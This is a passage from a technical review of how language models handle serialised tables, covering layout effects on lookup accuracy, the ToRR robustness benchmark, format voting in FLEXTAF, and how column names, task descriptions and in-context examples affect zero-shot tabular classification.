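The grid also helps to separate the number of columns from the length of the text. Ma and colleagues estimated how the odds of a correct answer change each time the rows or columns double. For row-major text, doubling the columns multiplies the odds by 0.41, while doubling the rows multiplies them by 0.80. If a model starts at 50% accuracy, its odds are 1 to 1, and the calculation is:

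```
double the columns:   odds 0.41,   accuracy 0.41 / 1.41 = 29%
double the rows:      odds 0.80,   accuracy 0.80 / 1.80 = 44%
```

Doubling either the rows or the columns doubles the number of cells, so the prompt grows by roughly the same amount. The extra length may account for some of the loss, but it can't explain why doubling the columns lowers the odds so much more than doubling the rows when the table is written by rows. When the table is written by columns, the pattern reverses, and doubling the rows multiplies the odds by 0.41 while doubling the columns multiplies them by 0.71.

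The grid included a third version, which wrote the values column by column but listed all the column names at the top. It scored 6.0% overall. To find the hours of the East pump in such a text, a model has to count to the right line and then count along it to the right value. A column-by-column layout therefore also needs each column's name next to its values.

If *TQA-Bench* used column-major JSON, the trouble with tall tables may help explain JSON's low scores, since database tables usually have many more rows than columns. This is only a guess, because column-major JSON from pandas also has a row number beside every value, which should make matching rows easier.

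### Scattered records without a table

To see whether the effect goes beyond tables, Ma and colleagues wrote lists of labelled records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=river". The records formed four groups, and each pair of groups shared exactly one value. Given two groups, the model had to name the value they shared. Using the same records each time, the researchers either kept each group in one block or split it into 2, 4, 8 or 16 fragments mixed with the other groups.

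This test covered only Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With 8 values per group, the model's accuracy fell from 36% when the groups were whole to 24% when they were fully mixed. With 16 values per group, it fell from 33% to 11%. Each doubling of the number of fragments lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

This supports the broad claim that models do better when related items are together. It supports the counting explanation less strongly, because every value here has its own label and the model doesn't have to count anything. The scores for whole groups are also low. Each group shares three values with other groups, so a model that returned any one of Red's shared values would be right a third of the time. The model may often have done no more than that.

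### What other researchers found inside the models

Ma and colleagues looked only at outputs and didn't identify a mechanism. But several other groups have examined how models process tables internally, and some of their results fit the counting account well.

The closest match is *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar lookup task on Markdown tables with 4 to 20 rows and columns, mainly with Qwen3-4B. A model's attention heads are small components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Zhang and colleagues identified 20 heads that link the row name in the question to the same name in the table. When they switched these heads off, accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 5.2%. Switching off the 20 corresponding heads for column names lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, less than switching off 20 heads at random. The model seems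 to find the row by matching its name, but to find the column in some other way.

The model appears to keep track of columns by counting. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate each cell's column number from the language model's internal activity. The estimate rose along each row and returned to zero at the start of the next. It was further from the true number in larger tables.

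They then added extra vertical bars before the target cell, which cut accuracy from 72.6% to 26.2%. Adding the bars after the cell had little effect (68.8%), and adding random characters of the same length before it left accuracy at 66.5%. So the model was counting separators, and the distance in tokens mattered much less. In relational locality, "local" therefore seems to mean few separators away, at least within a row.

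A model that finds rows by name and columns by counting should make the same errors that Ma and colleagues saw with wide row-major tables. The match is indirect, though, because Zhang and colleagues used different models and tables with at most 20 columns, and they didn't test column-major text. The Llama models they examined also seemed to handle the location step differently from the Qwen models.

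Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on three small models reading Markdown tables with up to 15 rows and 9 columns. The probes identified a cell's column number correctly at least 98% of the time, but its row number only 75% to 82% of the time. This can be consistent with models losing track of the column in row-major text, because a model that finds the row by its name doesn't need a row number. A column count that is nearly perfect in tables with up to 9 columns could also still fail in tables with 64. Bassi and Tomar caution that they measured what information is present and did not test whether the models use it to answer.

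Some evidence suggests that such counts become less exact as they get larger. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. They found internal features that track the number of characters since the last line break, and the features for larger counts each cover a wider range. When they altered the internal count, the model's line breaks changed. If models count columns in a similar way, they should easily tell column 2 from column 3 but often confuse column 52 with column 53.

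Models may use a kind of grid even for text that contains no table. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent who has which attribute with pairs of numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Moving the internal activity from one "cell" of this grid to another changed the attribute the model predicted.

### JSON, LaTeX and Markdown as a test

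Relational locality also implies that JSON should score highest in *TABQAWORLD*'s comparison of JSON, LaTeX and Markdown, especially on wide tables. All three formats were written row by row, but the JSON repeats the column name beside every value. This keeps each value near both its column name and the rest of its row, so the model doesn't have to count cells to match a value to its column.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of two of its models on about 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. WTQ has questions about Wikipedia tables, MMQA has questions that need several tables, and MMTU has many kinds of table tasks.

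| Benchmark | Model | JSON | LaTeX | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.2 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| MMQA | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| MMTU | Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.3 | 33.3 | 36.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 64.6 |

JSON leads in only two of the six rows, by a point or two, which is well within the margin of error. In the last row it trails Markdown by 18 points. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't look like a stable effect of format, because GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% with JSON and 67.7% with Markdown when the agent also had to predict a few facts about the table after each step, such as its size.

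So the prediction fails here, but the test is not very strict. The models worked as agents with tools for filtering rows and selecting columns by name, so they seldom had to count columns themselves. A proper test would give a model wide tables without tools, once as JSON records and once as Markdown.

*TABQAWORLD* also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it produces the next one. On 20 questions about a single table of gas plants, attention was more scattered when the table was text than when it was a picture. *From Table to Cell* (2026) reports that ordinary models, which read from left to right, spread their attention over irrelevant cells, while LLaDA-8B, whose attention runs in both directions, came closer to the cells people had marked as relevant.

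Scattered attention is only weakly linked to wrong answers. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, found that HTML scattered attention more than Markdown did, yet accuracy usually differed by only a point or two. Whether the middle layers locate the right cell seems to matter more. Across 200 lookup questions, those layers had missed it in 53% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

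*TABQAWORLD*'s attention comparison of JSON, LaTeX and Markdown is hard to interpret because it averages over all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, mixing the layers that locate the cell with many that don't. The average also can't show whether a model missed the row or the column, which is what relational locality is about.

### How far the result extends

Larger models probably count better. On Zhang and colleagues' tables, Qwen3-0.6B scored 38.8%, Qwen3-4B 90.0% and Qwen2.5-32B 98.0%. With a strong model, the reversal might appear only on much larger tables, or not at all. Ma and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters, but a later section describes how well Claude Opus 4.6 copied a column from a wide table.

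The synthetic values probably make the effect larger than it would be in practice. In a real staff table, a salary looks nothing like a department or a date of birth, so a model that miscounts by one column can often detect the error. Ma and colleagues used six-digit numbers as answers, with nothing to distinguish one column from another, so their tables lacked these cues. They leave natural tables to future work.

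The prompts also didn't let the models write out their counting before answering. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Markdown, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step raised its accuracy on ordinary table questions from 62.2% to 67.2%. A model that could number the columns before answering might do much better on the widest tables too. The small model scored 2.7% when answering immediately from an unhelpful layout, and even the 42.0% may be well below what it could reach.

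Ma and colleagues departed from their original plan by replacing Mistral-7B with Phi-3.5 Mini and dropping an experiment after finding that its prompts revealed the row. Neither change casts much doubt on the reversal, which is just as clear in the two Qwen models. For exact lookups in real applications, Ma and colleagues recommend running a database query instead of using text.

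## Thirty-five versions of each question: the ToRR benchmark

In Ma and colleagues' lookup experiment, two layouts had almost the same average score but opposite strengths on tall and wide tables. An average can also hide differences in a model's answers to versions of the same question. To measure these differences, *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 35 versions of every question. ToRR stands for Table Reasoning and Robustness, and its creators work at IBM Research, Stanford and two other universities.

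ToRR uses 100 questions from each of ten existing datasets, except for one that could supply only 79. WikiTQ contains questions about Wikipedia tables, FinQA covers financial reports, and TabFact tests whether a model can tell if a table supports a statement. Three datasets come from TableBench, a collection of harder questions about calculation, data analysis and facts. Three more require a written summary or description of a table, and the last requires the model to name the type of data in a column.

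Each table appears in seven serialisations. Four are CSV, Markdown, HTML and JSON. A fifth numbers the rows, and a sixth is a line of Python code that lists the table column by column. The seventh simply strings the cells together, so that the pump table would become:

```
pump hours failed North 120 no South 900 yes East 450 no
```

The researchers also made four altered versions of each table by shuffling the rows, shuffling the columns, swapping rows with columns (transposition), or adding empty rows. None of these changes should affect the correct answer. Seven serialisations of the original table and seven of each altered version make 7 + 4 × 7 = 35 prompt configurations.

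All versions of a question used the same instructions and solved examples. Most prompts contained five solved examples, but the WikiTQ prompts had room for only one. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 512 tokens. Each of the 14 models produced 34,265 outputs for the 979 questions, and the whole experiment cost about $2,400.

### Scoring performance and robustness

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave each model two scores. Performance, P, is its average score over all versions. Robustness, R, depends on the gap between the best and worst versions of each question:

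```
P = average over datasets of  [ average over questions of  (mean of s over 35 versions) ]

R = 1 − average over datasets of  [ average over questions of  (highest s − lowest s) ]
```

Here s is the score for one version of one question, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the question is "Which pump has run for the most hours?" and a model correctly answers "South" in 28 of the 35 versions. For this question alone:

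```
P = 28 / 35 = 0.80
R = 1 − (1 − 0) = 0
```

R would also be 0 if the model had got 34 versions right and one wrong. If it had got all 35 wrong, P would be 0 but R would be 1, since the answers would not vary in quality.

The table below shows some of the results, with P and R in the first two columns and the average scores on three datasets after them.

| Model | P | R | FinQA | TabFact | WikiTQ |
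|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Six of the ten datasets use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text, so a P of 0.50 doesn't mean that a model got half the questions right. No model scored above 0.19 on the two of these that ask for descriptions of scientific tables. Differences between models' scores are easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

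Models that perform better are mostly more robust too, but the two smallest models in the table have higher R scores than Mixtral 8x7B despite lower P scores. This may be partly because they fail consistently. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.04 on FinQA, so its scores there had little room to vary.

R is also very strict. A model with a 99% chance of getting each version of a question right, independently of the others, would get all 35 right on about 70% of questions (0.99^35). On nearly all the rest, it would get some versions right and others wrong, so its R would be about 0.70, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If the chance were 95%, R would be about 0.17. Adding versions can lower R but never raise it, so robustness scores from benchmarks with different numbers of versions aren't comparable.

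Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that the 35 versions also reduce the effect of contamination. If a model has memorised a question in one exact format, success on that version adds only 1/35 to its score for the question. This works if the memory depends on the format, but a model that remembers from Wikipedia who won a race can give the winner's name in all 35 versions.

### No best format, but many changed answers

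In ToRR, no serialisation was consistently better than the others across models and datasets, and any one model's overall performance differed by at most 0.06 between its best and worst serialisations. But the R scores correspond to an average gap of between 0.30 and 0.51 between a model's best and worst scores on different versions of the same question.

Both can be true if the model fails on different questions in different formats. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two formats and gets 45 right in both, 15 only in CSV, 15 only in HTML, and 25 in neither. It scores 60% with each format, so the averages show no effect, but switching formats changes the result on 30 questions.

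An invented model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's P and R shows how far this can go. Suppose that on 100 questions marked right or wrong, it always gets 35 right, always gets 35 wrong, and has an even chance on each version of the other 30. Then:

```
P = 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.50
R = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

standard error of one version's score       = √(30 × 0.25) / 100  = 2.7 points
standard error for a serialisation (5 versions)  = 2.7 / √5       = 1.2 points
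expected gap between best and worst of seven     = 2.7 × 1.2      = 3.3 points
```

This model has no format preference, but it answers nearly a third of its questions correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual gaps between serialisations average 2.7 points across the ten datasets, close to the 3.3 points expected from the model with no preference. The match is rough because the real datasets use several kinds of marking, but little or no format preference would be enough to explain Claude's results.

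The choice of serialisation does seem to affect other models' scores on some datasets. On TableBench's fact-checking questions, the best and worst serialisations differed by 23 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 20 for the 70B version and 22 for the 8B version. Chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large in three models at once. All three had their largest gap on this dataset, so the cause may be something the Llama models share. GPT-4o's largest gap on any dataset was 5 points. An overall average effect of at most 0.06 is therefore compatible with a much larger effect on one model and one kind of question.

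The structural changes had little effect on average either. Overall performance moved by about 0.03, in no consistent direction. This is a little surprising for transposition. A transposed CSV of the pump table begins like this:

```
,0,1,2
pump,North,South,East
hours,120,900,450
```

This is close to the column-major text that made such a difference in Ma and colleagues' lookup task. But most of the models in ToRR are far larger, and its tables are real. Opposite effects on tall and wide tables could also have cancelled out without showing in the results, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues break down the effects by dataset and model but not by table shape.

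Running all the cells together without marking where each row ends did not lower scores sharply, which suggests that models do not depend heavily on particular punctuation.

Because the models used greedy decoding, the changes in their answers must have come from the changes in the text. But that doesn't mean a model handles one format better than another. If it can barely answer a question, almost any change to the prompt might change its answer, even a synonym in the instructions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues favour this view, and describe the sensitivity to formats as part of a more general sensitivity to prompts. A useful control would be 35 prompts with an identical table and slightly different instructions. If those produced the same R, table format would have no special role.

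### How the choice of version changes rankings

Many people read a benchmark mainly to find out which model is better. If each model's score varies slightly between versions, models with similar scores can swap ranks.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured how well rankings agree with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). To calculate it, take m rankings of n models and add up the ranks that each model receives. When the rankings agree, the best model collects a very low total and the worst a very high one. When they disagree, every model gets some good and some bad ranks, and the totals end up close together. W divides the spread of the totals by the largest spread possible. Without ties, the formula is:

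```
T_j = the sum of model j's ranks
Q   = Σ (T_j − average T)²
W   = 12 Q / ( m² (n³ − n) )
```

Suppose CSV and HTML both rank three models A, B, C, while JSON ranks them B, A, C. The totals are 4 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C, with an average of 6:

```
Q = (4 − 6)² + (5 − 6)² + (9 − 6)² = 14
W = 12 × 14 / (9 × 24) = 0.78
```

For each dataset, the researchers drew 30 random sets of configurations, ranked the models by their scores on each set, and calculated W for the 30 rankings. On FinQA, W was 0.35 with one configuration per set and 0.93 with 11. These values correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.33 and 0.93 between pairs of rankings. On NumericNLG, one of the datasets of scientific descriptions, W rose only from 0.29 to 0.54. Most of the improvement came from the first eight or so configurations.

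A W of 0.35 is hard to reconcile with the models' FinQA scores. The three weakest models averaged 4%, 19% and 20%, while the other eleven averaged between 28% and 47%, and the choice of serialisation moved no model's score by more than 6 points. If the three weakest came last in every ranking, W would be at least 0.51 even if the other eleven were in random order. Some of the disagreement between rankings may therefore come from something other than format, such as smaller samples of questions.

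The value of 0.93 probably also overstates the stability of the rankings slightly. All the sets come from the same 35 configurations, so two sets of 11 have three or four in common on average. With sets of 35, every ranking would be identical and W would automatically be 1. The result shows that averaging over 11 versions makes the ranking depend much less on which of them an evaluator picks, but it doesn't test how stable the ranking would be with other wordings or new questions.

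Even with all the data, the 95% confidence intervals, or similar ranges from resampling the questions, did not separate 19 of the 91 possible model pairs (about 21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all have a P of 0.50, so there is little point in ranking them against each other.

Model rankings based on 50 questions in two versions each were about as consistent as rankings based on 100 questions in one version. Both require 100 outputs per model, but the first needs only half as many questions with known answers, which can be expensive when an expert has to write them.

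It may seem odd that a repeated question can be worth as much as a new one. A simple model of the error in a score, with n questions and k configurations, helps to explain it:

```
error variance = C/k + B/n + V/(n k)

100 questions, 1 version:    C     +  B/100  +  V/100
 50 questions, 2 versions:   C/2   +  B/50   +  V/100
```

C is the variance from a configuration that helps or hurts a model on all questions at once. B is the variance from the choice of questions, some of which suit the model better than others, and V is the remaining variation. Using two versions of each question instead of one halves the C term, and using half as many questions doubles the B term. In ToRR these two changes seem to roughly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out for an evaluator who used five questions in twenty versions each, because the B term would be far too large.

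### How much of the best score is luck

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also sorted each question's 35 scores from lowest to highest and averaged the scores at each position across questions. The lowest and highest averages differ so much that they look like scores from two different models. The highest average doesn't necessarily show what the model could do with the right table format, because each question's best score may come from a different version.

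We can test this reading with a program that answers yes-or-no questions by coin toss, with a fresh toss for every version. The chance that it gets all 35 versions of a question wrong is 1 in 2^35, or about 1 in 34 billion, and the chance that it gets them all right is the same. The program will therefore almost certainly score 100% if we count only the best version of each question, and 0% if we count only the worst.

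Choosing a single best configuration for the whole test is less extreme, but it has the upward bias described earlier. On 100 questions:

```
standard error of each score     = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100)  = 5 points
expected best of 35 scores       = 50 + 2.1 × 5        ≈ 60.5%
```

The factor 2.1 is the expected maximum of 35 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best score would overstate the program's skill by about ten points.

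Real models are much more consistent than coin flips, which would have an R of practically zero. The invented model, with a P of 0.50 and an R of 0.70, would score about 56% with the best single configuration and 65% with the best version of each question. Finding either one requires the answers, so it is more useful to know how much of that improvement someone could get without them.

### Choosing a format for each question

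Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXTAF*, tried two ways of doing this. They wrote each table in five formats: Markdown, a list of records, a list of rows, Python code for a data table, and a database with its columns listed one by one. Their first method trains a small language model, ELECTRA-Large, to predict from a question and its table which format will lead to a correct answer. Its training data came from separate questions that the model being tested had answered correctly with some formats but not others. The second method needs no training. The model being tested answers each question once with each of the five formats, and the most common answer is used.

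They tested Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder, each in two sizes. The table below gives accuracy on WikiTQ in per cent. "Five samples" means the model answered five times in one format, with some randomness, and the most common answer counted as its final answer. This gives the single format as many attempts as the vote. The last column counts a question as correct if any of the five formats solved it.

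| Model | Best single format | Predicted format | Best single format, five samples | Vote of five formats | Any format correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7 | 50.5 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.3 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 41.8 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 51.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 53.6 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 74.6 |

For Llama 3 8B, the any-format score is 24.1 points above the best single format. Voting recovers 8.0 of those points, or 33%. For the other three models, it recovers 33% to 37% of the gap. Predicting the format recovers less, between 4% and 29%. So even voting, the better of the two methods, left about two thirds of the apparent room for improvement unrecovered.

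Some of the gain from voting comes from having five attempts. For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, five samples in one format raised accuracy from 53.6% to 59.7%, and using five different formats added only 1.2 points. For the other models, different formats added about 7 points. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a low temperature (0.1), which makes five samples in the same format very similar, so part of the advantage of different formats may come simply from more varied attempts.

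Among questions that Llama 3 8B solved in only one format, the predictor picked that format 78.7% of the time when it was Markdown, but only 3.4% of the time when it was the list of rows and 2.1% when it was the Python table. It seems mostly to have learned that Markdown is often the right choice for this model. If questions had a best format for some recognisable reason, a classifier trained on thousands of them should have done better, though a stronger classifier might still find a pattern.

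On TabFact, where the answer is true or false, guessing can produce a high any-format score. Five random guesses would include at least one correct answer 1 − (1/2)^5 = 96.9% of the time. The four models' any-format scores were 96.9% (Llama 3 8B), 98.1%, 95.4% and 97.1%. Voting, which doesn't use the correct answers, gave scores between 77.9% and 88.5%.

The any-format score is a little more informative on WikiTQ, because most of the questions have many possible answers and a model rarely gets one right by guessing. A model that answers a question correctly in one format out of five probably has some ability to answer it, but not reliably.

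However, these experiments also changed how the models worked out their answers. With Markdown, the models reasoned in words, while with the other formats they wrote Python or SQL programs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a medal table with a final row of totals. Asked who won the most gold medals, Llama 3 70B wrote a program that included the last row and returned "Total", an error that had little to do with the punctuation around the cells. With Markdown, it reasoned in words and correctly answered "Brazil".

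The solved examples also affected accuracy. The database prompts used their own examples, and when Zhang and colleagues replaced them with the questions used for the other formats, Llama 3 8B's accuracy with the database fell from 31.0% to 16.1%. Reasoning in words and writing code tend to produce different mistakes, which makes them well suited to voting. Voting among ToRR's versions, which differ only in the table's text, might improve accuracy less.

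### Models since 2024

Nearly all the models in ToRR date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. ToRR's results appear to be in the February 2025 release of Stanford's table leaderboard, which came out before GPT-5. R scores for current models would be useful, especially on questions they don't already answer almost perfectly.

*TABVERSE* and the schema experiment found small average differences between formats for models from late 2025. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark covering many kinds of table task, also reports that recent models, especially the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, are less sensitive than earlier ones to the choice among Markdown, CSV and JSON. HTML still did worse than the others, and the models remained sensitive to the order of a table's contents. All these results compare averages, so they don't show how often GPT-5 gets a question right in CSV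 and wrong in JSON. ToRR shows that many answers can change between formats even when the averages are nearly equal.

Small differences between formats can also come from a test that is too hard. *GLEAN* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 885 TableBench questions in six formats. The model's F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answers, ranged only from 0.037 to 0.042. Almost none of its answers were exactly right in any format, so a worse format could hardly reduce the number of correct answers. The same model got 26% of 200 TableBench questions exactly right when it could write and run programs.

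## Column names, task descriptions and in-context examples in tabular classification

In most of the tests so far, the answer was already in the table. When the task is instead to predict whether the West pump will fail, a model can use information about pumps from its training only if the prompt makes clear that the row describes a pump.

Hegselmann and colleagues compared several ways of writing out a row for T0. With no labelled rows, full sentences such as "The age is 42" did better than a plain list of names and values, but the difference disappeared once they fine-tuned the model on 8 rows. They also shuffled the column names so that each value had the wrong name. This lowered scores only when they fine-tuned on no more than about 16 rows. In-context examples might not have the same effect as fine-tuning.

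How well T0 predicted without labelled rows depended on the subject. In predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars, its ROC-AUC was 0.84 with either no labelled rows or 64. Hegselmann and colleagues identified the features that most influenced the zero-shot predictions. The top five, mostly levels of education, were all among the top seven in a statistical model trained on the real labels. On a dataset of German bank loans, the zero-shot score was only 0.53, and four labelled rows raised it to 0.69.

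In *TABLET* (2023), Slack and Singh tested written instructions instead. For ten medical tasks, such as deciding whether a patient's symptoms could point to Ebola, they copied descriptions of the disease from medical references into the prompt. They measured F1, which here penalises both missed cases and false alarms. With no examples, the instructions raised the F1 of Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, by 20% and that of ChatGPT by 10%. With four in-context examples, the gains were 44% and 13%. (The abstract describes these larger gains as zero-shot.)

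Slack and Singh then tested whether the models were following the instructions. On six datasets they generated instructions with the class labels switched, so a model that obeyed them should have changed its answers. Flan-T5 kept a median of 52% of its predictions. The instructions had some influence, since a model that ignored them would have kept all its predictions. But two unrelated sets of guesses on a two-class task would also agree about half the time. Instructions can evidently raise a score even when the model follows their logic loosely.

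### Names and descriptions, separately and together

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of these parts of the prompt. It introduces a benchmark called TabLens, whose core is 24 established datasets from eight fields, including medicine, finance and criminal justice, and 8 datasets published after October 2024. Every task has two classes. The five language models are GPT-4o-mini (2024), Qwen3 in sizes of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters (2025), and the more recent GLM-4.7-Flash. Each prompt contained between 0 and 64 in-context examples, and the researchers drew each set of examples five times.

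They varied whether the prompt included the real column names and whether it described the task. For the West pump, the richest and poorest prompts would look roughly like this:

```
Names and description:
  Predict whether the pump will fail within the year.
  Answer 0 (keeps running) or 1 (fails).
  pump = West, hours = 700

Neither:
  Classify the row into two classes: 0 or 1.
  x1 = West, x2 = 700
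```

The table below gives the average zero-shot ROC-AUC on the 24 established datasets.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.564 |
| Description only | 0.641 | 0.608 | 0.624 | 0.660 | 0.589 |
| Names only | 0.682 | 0.653 | 0.637 | 0.678 | 0.637 |
| Both | 0.728 | 0.640 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.677 |

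Column names and the task description together raised the scores of the four larger models by 0.10 to 0.14. Names alone gave 44% to 65% of that gain, and they helped every model more than the description alone did. The smallest model gained only 0.03 from both together and did slightly better with names alone.

For three of the four larger models, the gain from adding both column names and a task description is bigger than the sum of the separate gains. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.057 from names and 0.016 from the description, a total of 0.073, but 0.103 from both together. This is probably because a model diagnosing diabetes can make better use of glucose readings when their column is called glucose instead of x2 and the prompt also specifies whether 1 means sick or healthy.

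Real names could also raise scores by letting a model recognise a public dataset it saw in training. Qwen3-14B recognised 11 of the 24 established datasets, but when Grushina and colleagues asked the models to fill in hidden cells, only two datasets showed any sign of memorised values. Qwen3-14B's zero-shot score was 0.076 lower on the recent datasets than on the established ones. The recent datasets are probably just harder, because the score of TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialised table model discussed below, fell by a similar 0.077 with 16 labelled rows.

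Whether anyone has written about the subject seems to matter more. On one recent dataset, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.995 without any examples at telling giant stars from dwarf stars using measurements such as brightness. On another, it scored 0.545 at predicting from sensor readings whether an industrial machine was at risk of failure. Astronomy textbooks explain the difference between giants and dwarfs, but no textbook covers the readings of one company's machines, such as our West pump.

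### Scores that cannot fall below 0.5

The models scored between 0.56 and 0.63 with no column names, task description or examples, which is surprising because almost nothing in such a prompt indicates which class is called 1. Much of this may be due to the scoring rule Grushina and colleagues used, which replaced any ROC-AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus the score, so 0.35 became 0.65. They argue that a classifier that ranks cases backwards can be reversed.

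That is true for someone who has labelled rows and can see that the ranking is backwards. A user with no labelled rows, which is the situation a zero-shot test is meant to represent, can't know whether to turn it round. The rule also raises the score that guesswork gets. Suppose a model's real scores on different datasets scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After the replacement, the average becomes:

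```
0.5 + 0.1 × √(2/π) = 0.58
```

Much of the scores in the "neither" row may therefore come from the rule. The rule raises weak results most, so names and descriptions could add more than the 0.10 to 0.14 in the table. It also makes some individual results hard to interpret. On a recent dataset about postpartum depression, Qwen3-8B scored 0.753 and the larger Qwen3-14B only 0.561. The smaller model may have been better at this task, or it may have gotten most of the cases backwards.

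The rule casts more serious doubt on another finding. Grushina and colleagues built 35 artificial datasets by using random neural networks to label rows of random numbers. The simplest datasets had 5 inputs and the most complex had 50. GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot score fell from 0.608 on the simplest to 0.526 on the most complex. From this and similar results, they conclude that zero-shot prediction is most promising below a certain level of complexity, which a user can estimate from the data alone.

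But these prompts had no meaningful names, no description and no examples, and the labels came from random networks, so no model could know how the labels depended on the inputs. If the true labels depend on a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in a row, a model that answers 1 whenever those numbers add up to more than zero will be right more often than wrong on about half of the datasets. When each score below 0.5 is replaced by 1 minus that score, this arbitrary rule averages 0.63 with 5 inputs and 0.54 with 50. These values are close to GPT-4o-mini's, so the fall in its scores needn't reflect any loss of ability.

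### How many examples the context is worth

The effect of in-context examples is easier to interpret, since examples at least show which class is which. The table below gives the average ROC-AUC on the 24 established datasets for different numbers of examples. TabPFN-3 Plus is a neural network for tables, trained largely on synthetic data. Like a language model given examples, it uses labelled rows without changing its weights, but it needs those rows to make any predictions.

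| Model | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.635 | 0.669 | 0.666 | 0.684 | 0.696 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.700 | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | – | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.814 | 0.845 |

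For Qwen3-8B, each of the first four examples added about 0.009 to the score on average, while each example between the 16th and the 64th added about 0.0004. GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen models achieved between 67% and 81% of their total gain by 16 examples. TabPFN-3 Plus started with a lower score but overtook them all by 32 examples.

Grushina and colleagues describe the language models as saturating. That may be a little too strong, because the two larger Qwen models still gained about 0.01 each time the number of examples doubled. TabPFN-3 Plus gained three or four times as much per doubling over the same range, so the extra examples contained much more information than the language models used.

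GLM-4.7-Flash is the only model whose score fell, from 0.748 with 16 examples to 0.723 with 64. This drop is doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports that GLM averaged 0.751 with 64 examples on all 32 datasets. For both 64-example figures to be right, GLM must have averaged about 0.83 on the eight recent datasets, where the other language models averaged between 0.66 and 0.75. The researchers tested GLM on only part of the benchmark, so its averages may cover different datasets.

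The paper's main practical claim is that zero-shot prediction can match a model given up to about 16 labelled rows. The table above supports a lower number, because the best zero-shot score, 0.733, is between TabPFN-3 Plus's scores with 8 and 16 rows, and closer to its score with 8. The paper also reports two different sets of averages for all 32 datasets. In the text, GPT-4o-mini scores 0.712 with no examples and TabPFN-3 Plus scores 0.753 with 16, a gap of 0.041. A table gives 0.722 and 0.732, a gap of 0.010. The figures in the text are probably right, because they agree with the paper's more detailed results for the established and recent datasets.

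The abstract makes a stronger claim about tables with columns of free text, such as product reviews. It says zero-shot language models do better on these than TabPFN-3 Plus with 16 rows. This is true when the models are given only the text columns (GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 and TabPFN-3 Plus about 0.54). On the complete tables, TabPFN-3 Plus scored higher, with 0.733 against 0.677 for GPT-4o-mini, but its whole lead comes from one dataset of student feedback, on which it scored 0.997. That score is suspicious because TabPFN-3 Plus scored only about 0.5 on the same dataset when either the text columns or the other columns were removed. Without this dataset, both models score about 0.70.

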